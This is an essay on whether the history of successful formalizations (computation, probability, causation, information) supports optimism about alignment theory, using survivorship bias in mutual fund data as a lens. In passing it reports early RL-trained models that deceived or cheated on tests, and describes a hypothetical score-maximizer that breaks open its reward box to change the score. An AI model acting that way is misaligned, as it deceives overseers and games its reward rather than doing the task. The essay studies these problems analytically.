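# Survivorship bias in arguments from past formalizations to optimism about AI alignment

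## Formalization, base rates and survivorship bias

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend, and some researchers expect much of the solution to come from mathematics. They point out that computation, probability, information and causation were once vague ideas and now have exact theories, and that notions such as "agent" and "goal" may be formalized too. Critics reply that these examples were chosen because they succeeded, and that the list omits unresolved questions such as what consciousness or meaning is.

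People want exact definitions for a practical reason. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, gives the example of a content recommender meant to benefit its users. If nobody defines "benefit", the engineers use something they can measure instead, such as the time people spend on the platform. Content that leaves a user angry or addicted then scores well, because it holds the user's attention.

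### Formalization: the case of computation

Formalization means replacing an intuitive notion with a mathematical definition precise enough to prove things about. The standard example is the effective procedure, which logicians also call an effective or mechanical method. Mathematicians before 1936 used the idea freely and easily recognised instances of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, yield the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake, be something a person could in principle carry out with only paper and pencil, and demand no insight or ingenuity from that person. Because nobody had defined the insight mentioned in the fourth condition, nobody could prove anything about what effective procedures as a whole can and cannot do.

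Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced the calculating person with a machine simple enough to describe completely. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape of squares that each hold at most one symbol. It scans one square at a time, and its condition and the symbol in that square determine what it does next. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change condition. Turing's first example writes the sequence 010101... with four conditions. In the first the machine prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. On this definition, a number is computable if some such machine can keep writing out its digits.

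Turing argued from the limits of a person doing calculations that these machines can compute anything such a person could. The person can use only finitely many symbols, since among infinitely many some would differ by arbitrarily little. They can also take in only so many squares at a glance and, by similar reasoning, need only finitely many states of mind. Each limit has a counterpart in the machine. Turing also showed that large classes of numbers are computable, including π and e, but conceded that all arguments for his definition are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". This is hard to avoid, because proving that a definition matches an intuitive notion would require the notion to be mathematical already.

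Weaker evidence did accumulate. Alonzo Church had independently proposed a very different-looking definition, based on repeated substitution of symbols, and Turing proved that the two define the same functions. Church wrote in a letter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Kurt Gödel found Church's version "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel seems to have been convinced only after seeing Turing's. The logician Emil Post complained that calling such an identification a definition hides the need to keep checking it.

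Turing did two separate things in that paper, and the difference matters for the rest of the argument. A question is vague when people don't agree on what would count as an answer, and a problem is precise when they could recognise and check a solution, as with a stated conjecture. The Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem") is to find an effective method for determining whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called it the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928, and Hilbert expected that such a method existed.

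Before Turing, the Entscheidungsproblem, the question of whether an effective method can decide the validity of every formula in first-order logic, was only half precise. If someone had produced a method, other logicians could have checked it, just as they could check the existing methods for simpler fragments of logic. But they could not have proved that no method exists, because that is a claim about every possible effective method, and nobody had defined what those were. Turing supplied a definition in terms of machines, then proved that no machine can decide validity. The proof is ordinary mathematics, so anyone who accepts the definition must accept that no effective method exists.

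A long record of solved conjectures is therefore a record of the second job. Alignment has some precise problems of its own. Levine describes one based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose each player is a program that reads the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. A theorem shows that two such programs do cooperate. The dispute about past formalizations concerns questions that are not yet this precise, such as "What is a goal?"

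### Survivorship bias: the case of mutual funds

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a selection, without seeing the rest. In the best-known story about it, the statistician Abraham Wald reasoned during the Second World War that bombers needed armour where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not returned.

Survivorship bias can be measured in investment funds. Funds tend to disappear because they performed badly, as Elton, Gruber and Blake observe in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996), and many commercial databases list only the funds still operating. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues included the missing funds in a sample of 2,071 US equity funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had closed, merged or otherwise disappeared by the end of the period. They compared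 each fund's return with the average for funds of the same declared type, first for the survivors and then for all the funds.

| Length of record | Survivors only | All funds | Yearly overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07 points |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66 points |
| 20 years | 1.02% | 0.08% | 0.94 points |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06 points |

Over the full 34 years, the surviving funds appear to beat their group by 1.30% a year, and about four fifths of that advantage comes from leaving out the funds that did not survive. Other estimates are similar in size. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart 1997), an earlier draft, cites estimates of 0.8% and 1.4% a year.

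The bias grows with the length of the record because a fund usually disappears after several poor years rather than one. A short record still contains many funds that will soon close, while a long one has had time to lose such funds. Carhart and colleagues show that if a single bad year were enough to close a fund, the bias would be the same at every length. The bias arises because closure depends on performance. If funds closed at random, the survivors would be a fair sample and their average would be unbiased.

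A bias of this size can reverse a conclusion. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, from the fund company Dimensional, reports how many funds reliably beat what known market factors would predict over a later period, 1991 to 2020. The share was 4.5% among surviving funds and 2.4% among all funds, while luck alone would produce about 3.2%. Someone who saw only the survivors might well conclude that a few managers have real skill, but the data for all funds don't support that conclusion.

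Even the corrected data are incomplete. Carhart and colleagues found no returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because the funds had been too small to appear in any published source, and they warn that their estimate is probably too low as a result. The history of ideas is likely to have larger gaps, because a failed attempt to make a notion mathematical may leave behind nothing, or only a few papers that nobody cites.

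### Base rates, reference classes and censored cases

Correcting for survivorship bias requires counting all the past cases, including the failures, and then starting from a base rate before considering what is special about the present case. A base rate is the share of cases in a group that turn out a given way, and the group of past cases used to calculate it is called the reference class.

The choice of reference class usually affects the base rate. In the data of Carhart and colleagues, 3.6% of all funds disappeared in an average year, compared with 4.5% of aggressive growth funds and 2.9% of long-term growth funds. Over ten years, those last two rates compound to a loss of about 37 funds in 100 and about 25 in 100. An aggressive growth fund belongs both to its own class and to the class of all funds, and arithmetic can't settle which of the two a buyer should use. The buyer at least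 has large classes that somebody has counted, whereas nobody keeps a register of attempts at formalization. Whether "goal" belongs with "computation" or with "meaning" is also nearly the question in dispute.

Censored cases, which are still open at the time of the count, are a further difficulty because their final outcome is unknown. On the last day of 1995, 1,346 of the 2,071 funds were still operating. This doesn't mean that 35% of funds fail and 65% succeed, because many of the 1,346 would close later and some had only just opened. Statisticians deal with this by counting closures per year of operation, as in the 3.6% figure. Unanswered questions present a cruder version of the same choice. Counting them all as failures assumes they will never be answered, and leaving them all out reintroduces survivorship bias.

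### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

People who work on alignment often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards of success. The word goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes a paradigm as an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers are divided into competing schools.

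Kuhn's fullest example is electricity in the early eighteenth century. One group of researchers took attraction and friction as the basic phenomena and treated repulsion as a side effect. A second group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Neither group could explain much about conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which led some of its members to try to bottle it. Their attempts produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win over the other researchers. Franklin's theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, which shows that a paradigm has to do better than its competitors but need not explain everything.

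Until that happens, progress is slow because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, each school spends much of its energy arguing with the others over fundamentals. Kuhn writes that every author in optics before Newton felt forced to rebuild the field from its foundations.

The description fits alignment fairly well, and it best fits agent foundations, the branch of the field that seeks mathematical theories of agency, goals and reasoning as a basis for safe AI. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry from the agent foundations group Dovetail, adds that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena need a theory. It describes many of the group's own problems as finding definitions or as "deconfusion", the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's word for making a muddled subject clear enough to reason about without contradiction. Levine's account of agents illustrates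 the lack of a shared definition. In a tradition from economics, a goal is a function that assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent tries to make the expected number high. In another, from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe, and the agent acts to make its observations unsurprising under that distribution. Levine can partly translate between these two definitions, which most of the electricians could not have done with theirs.

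Standards of success are also unsettled. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample is very small and had only one coder, but even a generous statistical estimate would put the practice in fewer than three papers in ten.

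The term "pre-paradigmatic" suggests that a paradigm is coming, and nearly all of Kuhn's examples are fields that did develop one (optics, electricity, heat, chemistry, geology). Kuhn himself was more cautious. He called the road to consensus "extraordinarily arduous" and left open which parts of social science had reached the end of it. The term fairly describes alignment's present state, but it isn't evidence about whether alignment will develop a paradigm.

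### Which optimism is at issue

The optimism in dispute is the confidence that researchers can formalize the central notions of alignment, and can do so in time to help. Levine cautiously supports the first part. Levine wants AI whose internal workings people can understand, whose behaviour they can steer, and which cooperates with them, and writes that defining and measuring those properties "seems within reach" "with great mathematical effort". Levine also reports that many safety researchers feel these three properties leave out something essential, and suggests that the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems at all until a sound science of AI exists. A person can therefore be hopeful about the definitions and still worry about the outcome.

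The words "in time" add a separate condition. Eight years passed between Hilbert and Ackermann's book and Turing's paper. According to Kuhn, optics had no generally accepted view of what light is from antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century. A list of what people eventually understood would count both as successes, but only the first came fast enough to help someone with a deadline.

Another argument for optimism rests on experiments with trained models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Leike bases this on how models have behaved as reinforcement learning (training by reward) has scaled up, but concedes that several early models trained heavily in this way were deceptive or cheated on tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several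 measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but does not take this to mean that the problem is solved.

Leike's optimism does not depend on whether anyone ever defines "goal". It is a claim about measured behaviour, which better measurements could overturn regardless of the history of mathematics. Someone who found the list of past formalizations worthless as evidence could still share it. Agent foundations researchers also distinguish their work from research that can rely on such measurements. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations*, says that experiments on existing models are useful for other parts of AI safety but not for this one, because the powerful agents it hopes to understand do not exist yet. Without such results, Altair has to rely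 more on the historical record.

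## The argument from past successes

Altair and other agent foundations researchers rely on a short list of famous historical cases, such as the formalization of computation and probability. People use these cases to support three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a vague notion can be turned into good mathematics, which a single success proves. A stronger claim is that people who try usually succeed, and judging it requires knowing how many have tried. The third is that engineers need a formal theory before they can build powerful AI safely. This claim is about the value of success, so it could be true even if success were very unlikely.

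### The famous cases and their gaps

In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) uses causation as the model of a problem that moved from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on agent foundations. Muehlhauser writes that philosophers wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought that only experiments could show it. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data within seconds. Muehlhauser places each part of the alignment problem somewhere on this path.

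Data can reveal causes without an experiment. Suppose a lawn gets wet either from rain or from a sprinkler on a random timer. Over the whole year, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated. On days when the lawn is wet, however, learning that it didn't rain makes it almost certain that the sprinkler ran. If no unmeasured factor affects two of the three variables (rain, sprinkler and wet lawn), and no effects happen to cancel out, this pattern is possible only if rain and the sprinkler each cause the wet lawn.

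Suppose rain wets the lawn and the wet lawn makes people's shoes muddy. Rain and muddy shoes are correlated over the year, but among days when the lawn is equally wet they are unrelated. The data would look the same if muddy shoes caused the wet lawn and the wet lawn caused the rain, or if the wet lawn caused both the rain and the muddy shoes, so we need common sense to rule those explanations out. This is why Muehlhauser says only that people can "sometimes" infer causes from data.

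The breakthrough also took longer than the essay implies. A commenter on a cross-posted copy points out that the biologist Sewall Wright had already solved a special case, in which effects are proportional to their causes and random variation follows a bell curve. Wright published that work in the 1920s, about seventy years before the date Muehlhauser gives.

The table below gives approximate dates for the cases that come up most often, along with something important that each theory leaves out.

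| Subject | Early statement of the question | Formal theory | What the theory leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1928, Hilbert and Ackermann | 1936, Church and Turing | How much time and memory a calculation needs |
| Probability | 1654, Pascal and Fermat on gambling | 1933, Kolmogorov | What a probability is, and which probabilities to start from |
| Information | 1920s, Nyquist and Hartley on telegraphy | 1948, Shannon | What a message means |
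| Causation | 1739, Hume | 1920s, Wright (special case); 1990s, Pearl and others | Which causes are at work when several arrangements fit the data |
| Learning from experience | 1739, Hume | 1960s, Solomonoff | Any way to carry out the full calculation |
| Chess by machine | 1836, Poe | 1950, Shannon | A method fast enough to use |

The waits range from eight years to nearly three centuries, and the starting dates are debatable. In the seventeenth century, Leibniz already hoped to settle disputes by calculation. If the count starts with him, formalizing computation took about 250 years instead of eight.

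In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (2015) considers probability an especially good analogy for alignment, because the people who tried to formalize uncertainty kept reasoning themselves into contradictions. Joseph Bertrand published a well-known example in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if "random" means choosing the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if it means choosing its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if it means choosing its midpoint at random.

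Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms removed the contradiction. They require that every event has a probability of at least zero, that the probability of some outcome occurring is 1, and that when events can't happen together, the probability of one of them happening is the sum of their probabilities. Anyone who uses the axioms must first specify which chords are possible and how probable each set of chords is, so Bertrand's three answers become correct answers to three different questions. But the axioms don't determine which question a person who asks about "a random chord" has in mind, so whoever applies the theory must choose.

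Another gap matters more for agent foundations. The axioms give probability 1 to any statement that follows from pure logic and probability 0 to its negation. Someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π may reasonably give it a one in ten chance of being 7, yet the axioms allow only 0 or 1. Soares lists the question of how to handle this "logical uncertainty" ideally among MIRI's open questions, and compares it to the one Kolmogorov answered. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a similar gap in theories of rational action, which treat the agent as standing outside its environment with a model that covers every detail of it. A real AI is a physical part of the world it reasons about, so its model has to fit inside that world and cover the AI itself.

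Optimists can fairly call such gaps the next problems to solve, since nobody could have stated them so clearly before the earlier theory existed. But the gaps are also a reason for caution. People used each theory for years while its gaps were still open, and a gap that does little harm in gambling or telegraphy might do a great deal in a powerful AI.

Chess differs from the rest of the list. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing automaton had to be a hoax. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess necessarily follows from another. The automaton was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by following every legal move and reply to the end of the game, then working backwards, assuming that each player picks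 the best option. A complete search would take far too long, and 46 years passed before the computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion.

Soares uses chess to show that solving a problem in principle helps people to solve it in practice later. Chess illustrates that well, but it is a poor example of formalization because the problem Poe and Shannon disagreed about was already precise. The rules, including the definition of checkmate, were exact, and anyone could have recognised a machine that played well. Alignment researchers still have to work out what "goal" means.

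### A definition that holds up under pressure

*Why Agent Foundations?*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), gives the most careful argument that good definitions are possible. It starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy for what people want stops being a good proxy once somebody optimizes for it. In the usual story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got a few enormous ones. Wentworth disagrees with the common conclusion that every proxy will fail if someone optimizes for it hard enough. He uses the phrase "True Name" for a mathematical definition that still captures the intended notion under that kind of optimization.

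Wentworth's example is a secure electronic device that gives off a faint radio signal. The designers want this signal to reveal nothing about the signals inside the device, so they make sure the two have zero correlation. An adversary later extracts the secrets anyway, using more complicated statistics.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the internal signal X be −2, −1, 1 or 2, each equally likely, and let the radio signal R have the same size as X but a random sign. X and R each average zero, and so does their product, because R's sign is random. Their correlation is therefore exactly zero. But an eavesdropper who squares R gets either 1 or 4, and so learns whether X was ±1 or ±2. The leak appears in a fourth-order statistic, which is an average of products of four signal values. X²R² averages 8.5, but would average only 6.25 if the signals were independent.

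Shannon's theory of information supplies a better requirement, zero mutual information. Mutual information compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the signals had nothing to do with each other:

I(X; R) = Σ p(x, r) log₂ [ p(x, r) / ( p(x) p(r) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, p(x, r) is the probability that x and r occur together, and p(x) and p(r) are their separate probabilities. In the example the result is 1 bit out of the 2 that X carries, because R reveals the size of X but not its sign. Mutual information is zero only if every pair occurs exactly as often as it would by chance, and then the eavesdropper can learn nothing about X from any calculation on R. Zero mutual information therefore rules out every attack that uses that signal alone, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, while zero correlation rules out only one family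 of attacks.

Readers raised two good objections in the comments under Wentworth's post. One was that nobody can confirm zero mutual information in a physical device, because a finite set of measurements nearly always shows some by chance. For example, two fair coins that each happen to land heads, heads, tails look related. Wentworth replied that small errors don't make Goodhart's law dangerous. If a measure is never off by more than ε, the option that scores highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its score may be ε too high and the best option's score ε too low. Disasters happen when a measure is accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong elsewhere. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't give an engineer a way to find out whether a particular measure is accurate everywhere.

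The other objection was that a device can pass Wentworth's test and still leak. Suppose the device's power use is a random bit, and the radio signal shows whether that bit matches a bit of the secret key. Neither signal alone reveals anything about the key, but an adversary who measures both can work out the key bit. The mathematics is correct, but the designer left the power supply out of the analysis. Another commenter concluded more generally that a True Name protects against clever uses of the signals a designer knows about, but not against signals the designer has missed.

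Even so, mutual information refutes the view that every definition must fail under pressure. Alignment would need similar definitions for optimization, goals, world models, abstraction and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). Wentworth explained to a puzzled reader how these concepts relate to human values, using an imaginary conversation between a philosopher and an alignment researcher. The philosopher says that Alice wants an apple. To write this down mathematically, the researcher needs a function that ranks outcomes, a model of the world to apply it to, and finally an account of what makes one variable in that model refer to a real apple and not just to Alice's sensations. Nobody has a generally accepted version of that last step.

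### How often attempts succeed

Soares makes a claim about how often such problems are solved, not only about whether they can be. Soares writes that humans have "a pretty good track record" with them and have had reasonable success at laying theoretical foundations decades ahead of the technology, given enough effort. As evidence, Soares cites the work of Turing and Church on computation, Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon and others on chess. Chess was never vague, so only computation and probability remain as examples. Soares adds that many people who set out to put foundations under a new field have succeeded. That is surely true, but "many" could describe a small fraction of those who tried. Soares does mention failed attempts, by people who reasoned themselves into contradictions about uncertainty, but Kolmogorov later formalized that subject. Apart from MIRI's own open problems,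 Soares names no subject that still lacks a theory, and that omission is central to the charge of survivorship bias.

Muehlhauser is more cautious than the essay's title suggests. He writes that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but "much less skilled at turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything out". His cautionary example is a theory of learning from experience that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Solomonoff's method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the observations come from. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. Each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else, and the method combines the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. After a long run of 010101..., short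 programs that repeat "01" will dominate.

Muehlhauser reports that some very sophisticated thinkers have said this solves the problem of induction, or how past experience can justify predictions. Muehlhauser thinks it doesn't fully solve the problem, but describes the reasons only as subtle. One limitation is that no computer can carry out the full method, so a reasoner that follows it is not among the programs the method considers and can't correctly represent a world that contains a reasoner like itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe this problem for agents that are part of their environment.

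Solomonoff's theory is an uncomfortable example for optimists, because it appears to formalize induction, yet experts disagreed about whether anything was missing. Muehlhauser warns that mistaking an incomplete formalization for a complete one could be fatal once people build an AI that can improve itself. The disagreement also makes the success rate of past formalizations harder to estimate. The rate is higher if Solomonoff's theory counts as a success than if a formalization must leave nothing out, and under the stricter rule probability and causation become doubtful successes too.

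Wentworth writes in the post that finding True Names "is absolutely possible and does happen", but that the skill is so rare that most people have never seen it firsthand. Wentworth does not claim that attempts usually succeed. In the comments, Wentworth gives a much longer list of notions that were once vague intuitions, including temperature, force, pressure, electric charge, continuity and equilibrium. This strengthens the case that formalization is possible across many subjects. But the list still contains only successes, and even a rare skill can produce a long list of results over several centuries.

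The sharpest exchange about frequency began when a reader asked why anyone should expect useful True Names to exist in general. The reader gave three kinds of reason for doubt, while admitting that most of the examples were bad:

- The exact theory may exist and be little help. The Standard Model of particle physics covers all the physics that matters for protein folding, but researchers needed AlphaFold, a trained neural network, to predict how proteins fold.
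- The definition may be exact and describe the wrong thing. MIRI has a formal theory of agents that build successors and prove facts about them, but what people want from a successor isn't that an agent can prove things about it.
- The question may have no answer. What is the True Name of a crab, or of a ghost?

Another commenter replied that almost every concept looks messy until someone finds the theory. Newton's early notes on optics mostly list facts, and only hindsight shows which of them mattered. The commenter agreed that "crab" probably has no True Name, but thought that a related question might, such as how crab-like things use abstractions to achieve their goals. The commenter wrote that people who have studied parts of the world that allow for regularities for long enough "are usually eventually successful". Even chaos and randomness turned out to have exact theories. The commenter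 expected agency to be harder than earlier scientific problems, but still solvable.

This is the clearest statement of the frequency claim, but it has two weaknesses. First, it applies only to parts of the world that allow for regularities, and often the only way to learn whether a subject does is to find them. Before then, a crab can look as promising a subject as a force. Second, the word "eventually" sets no deadline, whereas Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of this kind of work as "philosophy with a deadline".

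The reply about crabs is more persuasive, because people who formalize a notion often end up answering a different question from the one they started with. Shannon, for example, gave engineers a theory of how much information a channel can carry, but set aside what the messages mean. If the same happens in alignment, researchers may get an excellent theory of something close to the notion of a "goal", and will then have to find out whether the difference matters for safety.

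### Why build the theory first

Soares spends most of the essay arguing that safety needs a formal theory, and cites the track record only near the end, to show that the plan is realistic. The essay begins with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design never used the capacitors, which human designers consider essential. It used the circuit board's tracks as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The researchers would have missed this possibility if they had tested designs only in a simulation that left out radio waves. Soares concludes that testing is necessary but not sufficient, and that people also need to understand why the search should produce only acceptable solutions when a system is smarter than its designers.

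To show how much understanding is missing, Soares asks how anyone would program a Jupiter-sized computer to make as much diamond as possible. People do know how to write a program that, with unlimited computing power, would earn a high score from a sealed box. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the box, as Solomonoff's method does, and chooses the actions that should score well under the hypotheses not yet ruled out. This works as long as the box is indestructible, but if the machine can open it, the best plan is probably to break in and change the score.

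Diamond is harder still because no box reports how much of it exists. The machine would have to find the carbon atoms inside its own hypotheses, which are arbitrary programs with no labelled parts. It would also have to keep track of diamond after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program even with unlimited computing power. Soares argues that people who can't do that aren't ready to write a practical version, just as Poe wasn't ready to write a chess program.

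Soares concedes, though, that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without any formal theory of probability, and that in 2015 they were already improving these systems faster than they could explain them. Developers have since built far more capable systems without an agreed theory of agency. So a theory isn't necessary for building powerful AI, and the claim has to be that one is needed to build it safely. None of the famous cases tests that claim directly. For example, a flawed chess program loses games, and its programmers can fix it and try again.

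Wentworth also points to cases where a good solution came before the theory. Competition and reputation solved the problem of getting decent nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. People can therefore find a good solution by luck or by trial and error. But they also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often disastrously, and without a theory they couldn't easily tell which parts of a working solution were essential. Wentworth worries that an AI with the wrong goals would look fine at first, and nobody would notice the error until it was too late to correct.

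In a more modest version of the argument, the goal is only to reduce confusion. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) lists this case for deconfusion among the reasons people had given for MIRI's research programme. People were once thoroughly confused about infinity, electromagnetism and the origin of humans and animals, and later learned to reason about them coherently. Proponents argue that the same can happen with minds, agents and counterfactuals if researchers work on the confusion directly, and that researchers would then be better at predicting, noticing and fixing safety problems. They compare trying to align an advanced AI without that understanding to trying to reach the Moon without calculus or Newtonian physics.

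This version of the argument doesn't require research to end in a True Name. Abram Demski, whom Rice and Manheim quote, doubts that there is a true theory of rationality "out there in the world", but he works on agent foundations anyway because safety work seems fairly hopeless to him while people are so confused. The history also fits this lower standard better. Darwin achieved deconfusion about the origin of species almost entirely in words, and the theory of evolution became mathematical only decades later.

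The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out a drawback of the lower standard. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further layers of theory or engineering on it, as they do with physics, and imprecise if they can build at most one. Shah expects MIRI's theories to stay imprecise and doubts that such theories would help much, because there are too many steps between a general insight about agents and a working AI system. Richard Ngo objected that research on the safety of existing machine learning systems also reduces confusion, so agent foundations may not be the best way to reduce it.

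Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a precise theory would be enough. Dewey's examples were Solomonoff's method and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that uses that method. Both are exact and similar to what MIRI wanted, but neither seemed to have been useful in real AI systems. Rice and Manheim read Dewey's criticism as also implying that the theory will come too late to matter if someone builds advanced AI first.

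## The survivorship objection

In August 2025, an anonymous commenter on Altair's post *Agent foundations*, who doesn't work on AI safety, argued that comparisons with the theory of computation rest on a biased sample. Several other readers joined the discussion, and Altair replied to some of them.

### Computation as a model for agency

Altair describes agent foundations as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Agents exist in the real world, but Altair studies them by reading mathematics books, thinking hard and trying to prove theorems. Altair expects this to work because agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a thing is made of. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without checking physical machines.

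Some experience is still necessary. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine to him. But people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have done it without knowing about transistors. People also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Altair thinks today's researchers have likewise seen enough agents to work out a theory of agency.

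The commenter replied that "there is a huge selection effect here". People hear about the abstract mathematics that later turned out to be useful, because it makes a good story, but they never hear about the rest. The commenter expects the great majority of pure mathematics never to have a practical use. The commenter applies the same objection to a famous story about Einstein. When someone asked what he would have done if observations had contradicted general relativity, Einstein said he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. The commenter points out that this is a single story, which people remember because it is so impressive.

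This part of the objection is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians who study a structure for its own sake haven't failed if nobody applies it. How often pure mathematics gets applied is therefore little evidence of how often people succeed when they try to define an intuitive notion.

The commenter then makes a much stronger objection, about intuitive notions themselves. Computation has a simple and elegant theory, but it may be "sort of a one-off". There are other intuitive notions that nobody has managed to formalize nicely. Comparing agency with computation assumes that agency can be formalized nicely too, which is what is in question.

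The commenter also asks why so many of the examples come from physics, and borrows an argument from Richard Ngo. Ngo was responding to a thought experiment in which, centuries ago, one group expected planets to follow a simple rule and tried circles, while another group expected no simple rule. The first group was wrong in detail but closer to the truth. Ngo argued that the same conversation would go differently among sociologists studying happiness or investors studying start-ups. There, people looking for a simple rule might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions, while others made progress by trying things out. Some weeks later, Ngo changed sides and wrote in the same thread that sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics.

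### Leahy's doubt about metaphilosophy

The commenter gives examples of notions that resist formalization by quoting Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy's remarks come from a 2023 discussion of Wei Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people should do it, and Dai wants to understand it well enough to build AI systems that are good at philosophy.

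Leahy wrote that it wasn't clear "that there even is an actual problem to solve here". Leahy suspected that people who talk about metaphilosophy, like people who talk about consciousness, may not be referring to anything coherent. There may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as Leahy thinks there are no "right preferences". But Leahy also thought the opposite view was worth engaging with, in case there is something deep and universal to find, as there was with computation. Leahy therefore treated computation as a reason to keep looking, whereas the commenter thought it was probably an exception. Dai agreed that Leahy's suspicion was "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it.

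Leahy doubts whether there is anything to define. If "metaphilosophy" refers to nothing, its lack of a formal theory doesn't show that real things resist mathematics, any more than the lack of a mathematical definition of a ghost does. Still, a fair count of attempts has to include attempts to formalize empty words as well as hard subjects, because a researcher who is just starting can't tell which one they are working on and loses as much time either way.

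The counterexamples in Dai's post are better than those in Leahy's comment because they are closer to the problems of alignment. Dai worked on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from the fact that they exist as observers, and then on decision theory. Dai reports some progress on each but no full solution, and says that others had worked on both without solving them. Both subjects already contain plenty of mathematics. A list of successes leaves out these attempts, although the problems are still open and may yet be solved.

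Leahy mentions consciousness, metaphilosophy and preferences to illustrate a suspicion, so these failures are as hand-picked as the optimists' successes. They show that the optimists' list is incomplete, but we can't tell how incomplete without a count of successes and failures.

### Whether experiments are any different

The user aysja replied with a longer list of ideas that came from thinking rather than from experiments. It includes Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, formal logic, information theory and Turing machines. It also includes Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that a device must give off as heat to erase one bit of information. Given this record, aysja found it odd to call the approach a near-universal failure.

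On selection, aysja agreed with the commenter but thought the point proved too much, since most experiments also end up "in the dustbin" and nobody concludes that experimental science is hopeless. In aysja's view, people should choose a method that suits the problem, and a low base rate of success shouldn't rule out a whole approach. A base rate also leaves out how much the successes are worth. Since aysja credits this kind of thinking with a very large share of scientific progress, even rare successes could justify the effort, though aysja puts no numbers on this.

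The commenter answered that failed experiments are "the system working as intended". When an observation contradicts a scientist's prediction, the scientist drops or repairs the idea. Someone who works only in mathematics can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing and never find out. The commenter added that the ideas on aysja's list lasted because scientists tested them and corrected their flaws. Landauer's limit supports both sides. Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961 and experimenters confirmed it only in 2012, so the theory was useful for half a century without a direct test, but it did make a prediction they could eventually test.

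I think the commenter is right about the difference, and it also makes survivorship bias worse for theory than for experiment.

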